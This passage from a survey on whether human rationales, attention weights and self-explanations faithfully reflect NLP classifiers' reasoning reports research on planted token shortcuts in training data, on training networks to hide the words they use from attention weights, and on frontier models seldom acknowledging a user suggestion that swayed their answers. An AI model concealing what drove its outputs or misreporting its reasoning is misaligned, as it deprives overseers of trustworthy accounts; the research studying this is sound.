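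To separate these causes, Carton and colleagues also measured RoBERTa's accuracy, with and without training it on the marked words. In four of the six collections, RoBERTa was more accurate on the marked words alone than on the full text under at least one of these conditions. On MultiRC, for example, sufficiency was 0.85, which looks like a loss, but accuracy rose when RoBERTa was given only the rationale. This supports the first premise for several collections, but not for WikiAttack or SST, where the rationales were poor substitutes for the text.

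On e-SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell when it was first given only the marked words, and improved significantly after it was trained on them. But in neutral pairs, annotators could mark words only in the hypothesis, so a model trained on the rationales might recognise these pairs by the missing premise words. The marks would then reveal the label without containing the evidence for it.

### When the measure fails

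Carton and colleagues also describe cases in which the annotator made no mistake. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying down" in the hypothesis, and the annotator marked "sits" and "laying". RoBERTa needed these two words to predict a contradiction (comprehensiveness 0.999), but they were not enough on their own (sufficiency 0.002). A reader can see the conflict from those words alone, so Carton and colleagues attribute the low sufficiency to the model, which had not learned the expected rule.

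The other case is a friendly Wikipedia comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", which contains no attack to mark, so its rationale is empty. That rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 because RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. Its comprehensiveness was 0 because there were no words to remove. The rationale is the empty text itself, so the numerator in the normalised score is zero and normalising corrects the sufficiency to 0. Across the collection, normalised sufficiency was much lower than raw sufficiency for comments without attacks.

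Both measures also changed during training. After one pass through the data, RoBERTa's accuracy was stable, but the sufficiency of the FEVER rationales kept fluctuating. The annotations did not change, so these changes came entirely from the model.

Sufficiency therefore tests the annotation and the model together, and a low value does not show which is at fault. Testing the annotation alone would require new readers, and even they could not tell which words had convinced the annotator. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. This does not undermine the first premise, which requires only that the marked words are enough to determine the label. But it removes one reason to expect a model to use the same words, since even the annotator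 may not have used them.

### The right label from other evidence

A classifier can reach the correct label from evidence that an annotator did not mark. The surname "Kolstad", for example, appears mostly in newsgroup posts about electronics, so a classifier can use it to label a post by Joel Kolstad correctly. Poerner and colleagues consider this a more important objection to using human judgements than their cost, because an explanation should reflect the evidence the classifier uses rather than what people would use. Replacing "Kolstad" with another surname and running the classifier again would show whether it uses the name.

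Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, ran a test of this kind using actors' names in film reviews. They trained GPT-2 to classify short excerpts as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the 24,862 training excerpts, they replaced the actor's name so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then tested the model on about 10,000 new excerpts, each with the original name and with each of the two planted names in turn.

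| True label | Original name | Name linked to "positive" | Name linked to "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% correct | 97% correct | 54% correct |
| Negative | 70% correct | 33% correct | 87% correct |

The increases in accuracy matter more here than the drops in the two cells where the name was linked to the wrong label. When a positive review contained the name linked to "positive", accuracy rose from 84% to 97%. So in at least 13 of every 100 such reviews, the model reached the right label because of a name that no annotator would mark.

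A weaker link between name and label also reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points when the name contradicted the review, even though each name appeared in only 0.1% of the training data and one in five of its appearances had the opposite label. When the names appeared in 1% of the data, the model misclassified every review where the name and opinion conflicted.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in the last layers, which pick up the name and push the output towards a label. In one of the models, they ran the reviews with a random actor's name but replaced these heads' values with those computed for the name linked to "negative". This reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones. They therefore showed, without using human marks, that the model used the name.

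### What the score measures when the evidence differs

Suppose a model labels 100 sentences correctly. Each sentence has ten words, and annotators have marked one of them. The model relies on only one word in each sentence, the marked word in 70 sentences and a different word in the other 30. The table shows how five invented attribution methods would do.

| Method | Finds the word the model used | Finds the marked word |
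|---|---|---|
| Always right about the model | 100 | 70 |
| Wrong in 10% of sentences, at random | 90 | 63 |
| Wrong in 40% of sentences, at random | 60 | 43 |
| Prefers words that people tend to mark | 72 | 81 |
| Imitates the annotators | 70 | 100 |

The method that always explains the model correctly scores 70 against the annotation, while the method that imitates annotators scores 100. The second method explains the model correctly in 70 sentences, but only by coincidence.

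The gap follows a simple rule. Let $u$ be the share of sentences in which the model uses the marked word. In the remaining sentences, let $f$ be how often the method finds the word that the model used, and $b$ how often it picks the marked word instead. Then

$$\text{agreement} - \text{faithfulness} = (1 - u)(b - f)$$

For the fourth method, $u$ is 0.7, $b$ is 0.6 and $f$ is 0.3, so agreement exceeds faithfulness by 0.09. This difference comes entirely from sentences where the model uses a different word from the one the annotators marked. In all other sentences, a hit for one score is also a hit for the other. If the model always used the marked word, $u$ would be 1 and agreement would equal faithfulness.

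Researchers do not know $f$ or $b$ for a real model. They can roughly estimate $u$ by removing the marked word from each sentence and counting how often the prediction changes. They could then restrict the comparison to the sentences where it changes. Sarti and colleagues took a similar precaution by reporting results separately for translations that needed the context.

### What it means for a model to use a word

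A model can use a word in more than one sense, so defining a faithful explanation as one that shows what the model uses does not give each word a single correct score. For example, one comment in WikiAttack contains two insults, but the annotator marked only one. RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same when it was given only the marked insult (a sufficiency of 1.0). The prediction also hardly changed when that insult was removed (a comprehensiveness of 0.001), because the other insult was still there. Methods can therefore give the marked insult very different scores and still be correct, as with "bad" in "not bad at all". Occlusion can score it near zero, while a method that adds words to an empty text can score it high.

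Such redundancy seems to be common. Carton and colleagues randomly deleted more and more of the marked words and recalculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For film reviews, WikiAttack and SST, the rationales stayed sufficient through many deletions while their comprehensiveness fell quickly, as happens when several words each carry enough evidence. For e-SNLI and MultiRC, sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, which suggests that some words matter only in combination. In both cases, there is no single correct ranking of individual words for the annotation to match.

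*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that an attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes to the input and a stated tolerance. Its scores must predict the effects of those changes within the tolerance, and the model's training must have included such changes. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, while people want to know the effect of removing a word. Methods that delete or mask words fail the second if the training data had no texts with gaps. The second condition would also rule out sufficiency and comprehensiveness for RoBERTa in its usual form, since Carton and colleagues removed words from the input of a model that had been given complete texts.

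### Comparing methods with each other

Defenders of human annotation can drop the claim that the scores measure faithfulness and claim only that they rank methods correctly. Poerner and colleagues take this view of their own imperfect references. The ranking is correct for the first three methods in the table above, which score 70, 63 and 43.

The ranking is safe there because the errors are random. If a method is right in a share $r$ of the sentences, whether or not the model used the marked word, and otherwise picks one of the other $n - 1$ words at random, its agreement is

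$$u\,r + (1 - u)\,\frac{1 - r}{n - 1}$$

This increases with $r$ whenever $u$ is greater than $1/n$. With ten words per sentence, the better method scores higher if the model uses the marked word in more than 10% of the sentences. Most models that solve a task well probably meet this weak requirement.

The requirement that errors be unrelated to the annotation is harder to meet. The fourth method in the table agrees with people even more than the method that is always right about the model, because its errors fall on words that people mark. Real methods also favor certain kinds of words, as Kamp and colleagues found for nouns and articles. A large gap in agreement between two methods is therefore better evidence about their faithfulness when they favor similar words.

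### Constraining the model

Researchers can also try to make the second premise true by limiting what the model can use. Ding and Koehn's probe does this to a small extent by predicting only singular or plural, but it can still take the number from the wrong noun.

A stricter version is to train and test a model on only the marked words, as Carton and colleagues did in their accuracy tests. Such a model cannot use "Kolstad", but an explanation of it would also contain only marked words, so every method would agree with the annotation and the comparison would be pointless. An intermediate option is to train a model on full texts and penalise it for relying on unmarked words. The penalty requires a measure of reliance, and if that measure is an attribution method, the later comparison will favour that method.

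Training a model on masked texts, in line with the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, makes deletion tests more trustworthy, because texts with gaps then resemble its training data. It does not force the model to use the same evidence as people. Like the probe, all these changes have the drawback that the explanation describes a different model from the one already in use.

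### Planting the evidence

Another solution is to plant evidence in the data, so that researchers know what the model uses. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) starts from the practical problem that attribution methods can disagree about the same word. In one sentence from a film review, the gradient norm scored "eastwood" highest of all the words, LIME and gradient×input scored it lowest, and integrated gradients put it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier linked certain names with a label could not tell from these scores whether it did.

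Their protocol adds examples to a real dataset, increasing its size by 20%. Each added example is an ordinary text with special tokens inserted at random positions, and these tokens determine its label. There are three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** the text gets label 0 if it contains "#0" and label 1 if it contains "#1".
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present.
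- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The last two resemble shortcuts in real reviews. Other researchers have found that when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT largely ignores the rest of the text. The "3" alone would not indicate a negative verdict. To keep the model from relying on half of a two-token shortcut, Bastings and colleagues also added single special tokens to ordinary texts without changing their labels.

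They then checked that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, the models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data got 50% right, which is chance, so nothing else in these texts could have revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of no more than 0.6 percentage points.

The evaluation needs no annotators because the planted tokens are known to be the evidence and serve as the reference. Bastings and colleagues take as many top-scoring tokens as the shortcut contains (one or two) and calculate the precision. The table shows the results for sentences from film reviews. Integrated gradients uses a mask token as its baseline for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies.

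| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient×input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

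The gradient norm is nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically finds one of the two tokens and misses the other. Gradient×input is much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. A method that finds single-token shortcuts may still miss those that involve two tokens. On long film reviews, gradient×input found all single-token shortcuts in the LSTM, but its precision was 0.35 for a token in context.

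These results support the human-annotation ranking of the gradient methods, but suggest that comparison with people may have ranked LIME wrongly. On BERT, Atanasova and colleagues and Zaman and Belinkov both found that the gradient norm agreed with people much better than gradient×input with its values averaged for each word. The planted shortcuts put the two methods in the same order. Bastings and colleagues use a dot product instead of an average, but both rank the words the same way. LIME was among the worst methods in Zaman and Belinkov's comparison with human highlights, but the second best on the planted shortcuts. Zaman and Belinkov used 50 altered copies per text, and Bastings and colleagues found that LIME improves with more copies, although even 100 were enough for a precision of 0.89 on BERT's single tokens.

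A planted shortcut is unusually easy for an explanation method to find because its tokens occur nowhere else, they determine the label completely, and the model learns their embeddings for this purpose alone. A method that finds "#1" may still miss a surname like "Kolstad", which is usually but not always a sign of electronics. Eshuijs and colleagues criticise earlier tests for using only extreme cases like "#1", and their own test uses actor names, which are closer to real data. But the names do not always decide the prediction, so it is less certain which word should get the highest score in a given review, and knowing this exactly seems to require artificial data.

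The protocol also covers only shortcuts that consist of specific words. If a model relied on the length of a review or the overlap between two sentences, there would be no specific tokens to find. Bastings and colleagues trained one copy of each model and ran each test once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Highlights that models give for their own answers

Current chat models can name the words behind their answers without an attribution method. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compares these words with human rationales and with the results of two attribution methods, LRP and gradient×input. A later revision covers newer models, namely versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

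Brandl and Eberle had models classify texts and, when the answer was correct, asked them for the relevant parts of the input. They measured the overlap with human rationales using Cohen's kappa. On English film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles with signs of forced labour, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, with the highest values for excessive overtime, where words like "hours" and "day" stand out. On claims about climate change, it was between 0.12 and 0.24. The human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.36 on the climate data, so a low kappa there reflects the task as much as the models.

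To test faithfulness on the film reviews and the forced-labour articles, Brandl and Eberle masked the selected words one by one and measured how fast the model's preference for the correct answer declined. Masking the models' own highlights produced the steepest decline, at least for the first 5% to 10% of the text. Human rationales came close, LRP was usually less effective, and gradient×input was the weakest. They conclude that models' own highlights are faithful and can be more faithful than human rationales.

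However, the comparison between highlights and attribution methods is not quite fair. Highlights have no order, so Brandl and Eberle created one by masking, at each step, the highlighted word or words that lowered the model's preference the most. This order is based on the same quantity that the test measures, while LRP and gradient×input used their own rankings. When they masked the highlighted words in random order instead, the effect was considerably weaker. The comparison between human and model highlights is fairer because both were ordered in the same way.

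The attribution methods' agreement with people was further reduced by high scores for formatting tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, and for items like "Reuters", "CNN" and dates. A source label in a news article resembles "Kolstad", and a classifier trained on this collection might well have learned it as a shortcut. That is less likely here because these models were not trained on the task. Their internal calculations may still depend on the start marker, in which case a high score is correct even though it gives a reader no information about forced labour.

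### Do plausibility and faithfulness conflict?

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, tested six attribution methods on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for sentiment, requests to a voice assistant and newsgroup topics. They conclude that faithfulness and plausibility can go together, because Shapley values and LIME did well on both. On the newsgroup posts with BERT, removing the words with the highest Shapley values lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.89. The drop was 0.69 for LIME and 0.22 for integrated gradients.

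The faithfulness tests favour Shapley values and LIME because the tests measure what happens when words are missing, which is also what these two methods estimate. Gradient methods estimate something different, so part of the gap between the methods reflects the choice of test.

The evidence on plausibility is even weaker. The reference rankings came from GPT-4, and Lu and Ma checked them against those of one NLP researcher. The attribution methods' full rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. On the sentiment and voice-assistant data, Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4, a result Lu and Ma emphasise, but those texts average only 7 to 9 words, so four words chosen at random would share about 45% to 54%.

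Removing the words GPT-4 ranked highest from the newsgroup posts lowered BERT's probability by 0.58, a larger drop than for any other method except Shapley values and LIME. GPT-4 ranked the words from the text and the label, without access to BERT. So on these texts, a good guess about which words a reader would find important was also a fairly good guess about which words the classifier used, and the second premise was roughly true.

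Faithfulness and agreement with people conflict when the model relies on a word people would not mark, such as a surname, but not when it relies on the words they would mark. An average over a dataset mostly reflects how often each case occurs.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) varied only how they asked the same models for an explanation. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, labelled film reviews and e-SNLI pairs. Each model was then asked to edit the text as little as possible so that its own label would change. The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if the model gave the edited text a different label. They measured agreement with people as the share of edits that fell within the human rationale.

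Larger models changed the label more often, and their edits overlapped more with the human rationales (the correlations with model size were 0.87 and 0.78). But when Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it, overlap with the rationales rose and the share of successful label changes fell. The request apparently led the models to choose words that look like evidence, whether or not changing them would change the label. Ranking the explanations only by agreement with annotators would therefore have placed the less faithful ones higher.

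If a model edits a text and its label changes, that is limited evidence about why it chose the original label. A model might have labeled a review positive because of an actor's name, then replaced "delightful" with "dreadful" and labeled the new version negative. The edit would count as both faithful and human-like, even though it left the name unchanged. The test shows that the model can make an edit that changes its label, but several different edits would usually do so.

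### Tests on current models

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests based on removing words do not suit explanations that language models write about themselves, partly because a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If the answer changes after a word is removed, the removal might not be the cause. Repeating each test several times would reduce this problem.

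*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) checks whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict how the first will answer related questions, rather than using removal tests. The explanations helped for every model tested, correcting between 11.0% and 36.5% of the mistakes that the second model would otherwise have made, so they contain some information about the models' behaviour. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

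Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, also used removal, but removed a whole piece of information instead of single words. They asked eleven frontier models short questions in which the user also suggested an answer, and had each model state at the end what it had relied on. Then they asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had first given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model had not followed the suggestion, or if it gave the same answer in at least three repeats. They excluded cases where the model followed the suggestion and gave that answer in exactly two repeats.

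Nine of the eleven models acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential cases, was at most 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

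Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller models on the models' own answers, after correcting the final statement in each answer to match the result of the removal test. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.86. A model trained instead to report the influence in its reasoning reached 0.74 there but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part that users see.

They also tried a rule that needs no model and credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. The rule scored 0.76 to 0.89, well above all the frontier models, because the smaller models rarely gave a wrong answer that matched a suggestion unless the suggestion had influenced them. On only the answers that matched the suggestion, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.74 to 0.80, while the rule fell to 0.50 because it credits the suggestion every time. Researchers who compare attributions with human marks could run a similar check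 by reporting results separately for texts where the model does not use the marked words.

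## Attention weights compared with human attention

Attention in a neural network is a set of weights for averaging vectors, while human attention can mean either the words a reader looks at or the words a reader relies on to reach a judgment, which are not always the same. Because of the shared name, people may assume that a high weight on a word means the model based its prediction on that word.

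Researchers argued about this reading mostly with networks simpler than transformers. The typical example is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ at each word. A single attention layer then computes a weight for each vector and averages them:

$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t\bigl(v^\top \tanh(W h_t)\bigr), \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

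Training sets the values of $v$ and $W$, and the network predicts the label from $h_\alpha$ alone. The attention weights apply to positions in the text rather than to words, because the vector at each position also contains information from other words. If the vector at "time" has a high weight in "a waste of time", the network may be using information about "waste" stored there.

### Different weights, same prediction

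Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both on text classification, question answering and entailment. For the first, they used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows the average correlations, given as a range where they differ between labels. The last column is for a network that processes each word separately before averaging.

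| Dataset | LSTM: weights and gradients | LSTM: weights and leave-one-out | Separate words: weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts on two sports | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

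Attention weights match gradients much better when the network does not mix words before the attention layer, and Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing lowers the correlations. Unimportant words ranked in random order could also lower them. But that should affect every pair of measures, and gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than either did with the LSTM's attention weights, except on the sentence pairs.

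To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors and replaced the weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In a review that called a film "a waste of time", the network gave "waste" a high weight. Moving that weight to "was" left the output at 0.01, a confident negative. Random shuffling typically changed the output by 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. The main exception was patients with diabetes, whose records contain a few nearly conclusive words, and moving weight away from those words changed the prediction.

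A little algebra shows how such different weights can be interchangeable. Write each vector as the average vector plus a deviation, $h_t = \bar{h} + d_t$. Because the weights sum to one,

$$h_\alpha = \bar{h} + \sum_t \alpha_t d_t$$

If the deviations are small, the weights hardly matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites a study that found that an LSTM's vectors are very similar across positions. The network may therefore have stored the evidence from "waste" at many positions, including "was", and used it under both sets of weights. In that case, the prediction has only one explanation, which can't be read from the weights.

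### Weights that a trained network would produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their experiments with replaced weights. A network's attention layer is trained together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and did not show that any trained network would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 attention weights and only one output, so many combinations of weights must give the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also consider attention to be *an* explanation, and finding another does not make it false.

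Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests. One fixes all weights at the same value to see whether the network needs attention. On two news datasets, including the newsgroup posts, this lowered F1 by less than 0.01. They excluded both datasets because shuffling weights that a network doesn't need is weak evidence about attention in general. Another test retrains the network from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary for that reason alone. The weights were stable on SST but varied considerably on records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights for those records less remarkable.

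In the third test, a simple classifier that processes each word separately has to use weights supplied from outside. The fourth trains a second network, $a$, to imitate the predictions $\hat{y}_b$ of the original network $b$ while producing different weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the weights, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The table gives F1 for the original LSTM and for the simple classifier with weights from different sources.

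| Dataset | LSTM, own weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple, equal weights | Simple, own weights | Simple, LSTM's weights | Simple, imitator's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

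Imitators with very different weights classified the texts as well as the original networks, so even weights that a network computes itself are not unique. But a given change in weights shifted the predictions more than in Jain and Wallace's experiments. On three of the four datasets, the imitator's weights also helped the simple classifier much less than the original LSTM's weights did.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original weights capture something meaningful about the relationship between words and labels. This conclusion is more about the task than about how the LSTM makes its predictions. The weights help the simple classifier whenever they highlight informative words, whether or not the LSTM relied on those words. The LSTM also computes its weights from vectors that contain context, so the weights may provide information that the simple classifier cannot compute.

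The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the alternative weights are a concern for anyone who wants a single faithful account of a prediction. They defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations, whereas Jain and Wallace asked whether its explanations are faithful.

Bastings and Filippova approach the dispute by asking who needs the explanation and why. In most of these studies, the implied user is a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most. Saliency methods are designed to measure this, and they typically cover the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova find it odd that researchers validate attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients directly, with one extra pass through the network.

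Bastings and Filippova base their argument on what the methods are meant to measure, and support it with no new experiment. A particular saliency method can still fail. Gradient×input, for example, was no better than chance at finding the subject for GPT-2 small. Bastings and Filippova also accept that attention may matter more in some tasks than in others. Using equal attention weights makes translation substantially worse, while random weights hardly affect text classification.

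The same problem appears in newer language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. On the prompts where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The average weights therefore do not explain why the model sometimes disobeyed, although averaging over heads and layers could hide a difference in a few heads.

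### Hiding words from the weights

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to keep using certain words while giving them almost no weight. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^\top m)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for each word to be hidden and 0 for the others, so $\alpha^\top m$ is the total weight on the hidden words. The penalty grows as that total approaches 1. The table compares ordinary training with training under a mild penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$). The first column of results shows how accurate a network can be without the hidden words in its data.

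| Task and network | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: weight on the words | Penalty: accuracy | Penalty: weight on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or other physician, LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Gender in biographies, LSTM | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| Gender in biographies, separate words | 66.8% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.4% | 3.4% |
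| Sentiment, LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |

The gender task gives the clearest evidence. Pruthi and colleagues labelled each biography by its pronouns alone, and the LSTM still classified every biography correctly when the pronouns had practically no attention weight. Since a network without access to the pronouns got only 63.3% right, the LSTM must have used them.

An LSTM can still use a pronoun with a low attention weight by copying information about it into the vectors of neighbouring words. A network that processes words separately cannot do this, but it can make the pronoun's vector longer. The pronoun contributes $\alpha_t h_t$ to the average, so if its weight falls by a factor of thirty, a vector thirty times as long keeps its contribution the same. Pruthi and colleagues observed these longer vectors in models where information could not pass between words.

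Penalizing attention to certain words sometimes reduced accuracy. In the sentiment task, each review was paired with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, and the penalty applied to the entire review. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, so it only partly managed to use evidence from the review without placing attention weight on it.

Ordinary training has no such penalty, so these results don't show that the attention weights it produces are misleading, but they show that attention weights lose whatever value they had as evidence once training rewards a particular pattern of attention. The same applies when training rewards attention to the words people have marked.

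### Weights compared with marked words

In 2020, Sen and colleagues had crowd workers mark the words in Yelp reviews that mattered for the sentiment, and compared these "human attention maps" with the attention of neural classifiers. The workers chose which words to mark, so the maps are human rationales rather than records of where the workers looked.

Attention sometimes matches human annotations better than saliency does. In the ERASER results for reports of clinical trials, attention matched the annotations much better than gradients or LIME did. Stevens and Su found something similar for BERT using editors' corrections as the reference. They summed the last layer's attention weights from the classification token, whose vector BERT uses to predict the label, across all heads. These sums ranked misspelled and deleted words higher than gradient×input did, and the difference was larger for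 deleted words.

How well attention weights match human attention depends on the layer and the model. Agreement dipped in BERT's eleventh layer, where full stops received much of the weight. SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, matched the editors less closely than BERT did in the last layer but gave misspelled words high weights in early layers. An analyst who can choose among twelve layers is likely to find one whose weights resemble human attention.

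Stevens and Su also found that BERT was about 12% more confident when the word with the highest weight was one the editor had removed. They take this as a sign that BERT learned to judge sentences much as people do. But an obvious spelling mistake could produce both a high weight and high confidence, even if the prediction depended on something else. Masking the word and running BERT again would test whether the prediction depended on that word.

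Mihaila compares BERT's attention weights with random choices and other methods. The table below gives token F1 scores. It includes attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through all layers to trace them back to the input.

| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | Grammar (CoLA) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
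| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| LRP | 0.339 | 0.355 | 0.372 |

On sentiment and hate speech, the last layer's attention weights score moderately better than chance and close to LRP. Rollout uses more of the network but scores much worse than chance on sentiment. On CoLA, random words score higher than every established method. The cut-off probably caused this, because each method had to select 15 words per sentence and most CoLA sentences are shorter. A method that selects nearly every word gets the same F1 however it ranks them, which would explain why all twelve established methods score between 0.32 and 0.36.

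### Weights compared with gaze

Eye-tracking comes closer to the everyday meaning of attention, but gaze is a poor substitute for a rationale because it also reflects how hard each word is to read. Readers often skip short, common words. In "The cinematography was not good", a reader would probably spend the most time on "cinematography" and might not look directly at "not", although "not" makes the sentence negative. Difficulty with one word can also increase the time spent on the next.

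A correlation between a model's scores and reading times therefore means little until it has been compared with simple predictors such as word length and frequency. One way to do this is a partial correlation, which removes the part that both measures share with length:

$$r_{sg \cdot \ell} = \frac{r_{sg} - r_{s\ell}\, r_{g\ell}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{s\ell}^2)(1 - r_{g\ell}^2)}}$$

Suppose attention scores correlate with human gaze time at 0.4 and with word length at 0.5, and gaze time correlates with word length at 0.7. The partial correlation between attention scores and gaze time, controlling for word length, is then only 0.08. Nearly all of the apparent similarity to human readers comes from both measures tending to be higher for longer words, and word frequency could account for the rest.

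Hollenstein and Beinborn reported in 2021 that reading times correlated strongly with gradient-based saliency in language models but not with attention weights. In 2022, Eberle and colleagues used recordings of people reading for a specific task, such as judging sentiment. Training a transformer on the same task did not make its attention more similar to the readers' gaze. Such training would probably have helped if gaze mainly showed the reasons for a judgement, so gaze seems more likely to reflect largely the work of reading, which is much the same for any task.

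Gaze has not helped much as a training signal either. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) describes an experiment that used eye-tracking data to guide transformers in working out what pronouns refer to. This mostly brought no improvement, even though the layers tried included the one whose attention best matched the gaze data.

### Training a model to match rationales

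If a network's weights don't match human rationales, researchers can train the network until they do. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this for sentences in which one person or thing has an attitude towards another or affects it. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", their LSTM originally gave the most weight to "Medicare". The human rationale is "hurt". They added a term to the training objective that measures the distance between the human marks $A$ and the weights $\alpha$:

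$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_t A_t \log \frac{A_t}{\alpha_t}$$

$A$ divides a total of 1 equally among the marked words, or among all words if the sentence expresses no relation between the two. The labels improved by 4.9 to 8.3 points in four tests on two datasets. About 100 rationales were enough for a gain of roughly 2.5 points.

Unlike many later studies, this one also checked whether the model used the words with high attention weights. Zhong and colleagues used occlusion to identify the most influential word in each sentence, then counted how many words they had to check, starting with the highest weight, before finding that word. The GFBF dataset covers helping and harming, and MPQA covers attitudes in news texts. The GFBF figures are for correct predictions.

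| Dataset and training | Words to check | Weight on the words ranked above |
|---|---|---|
| GFBF, labels only | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| GFBF, 100 rationales | 2.06 | 0.12 |
| GFBF, all rationales | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| MPQA, all rationales | 16.98 | 0.69 |

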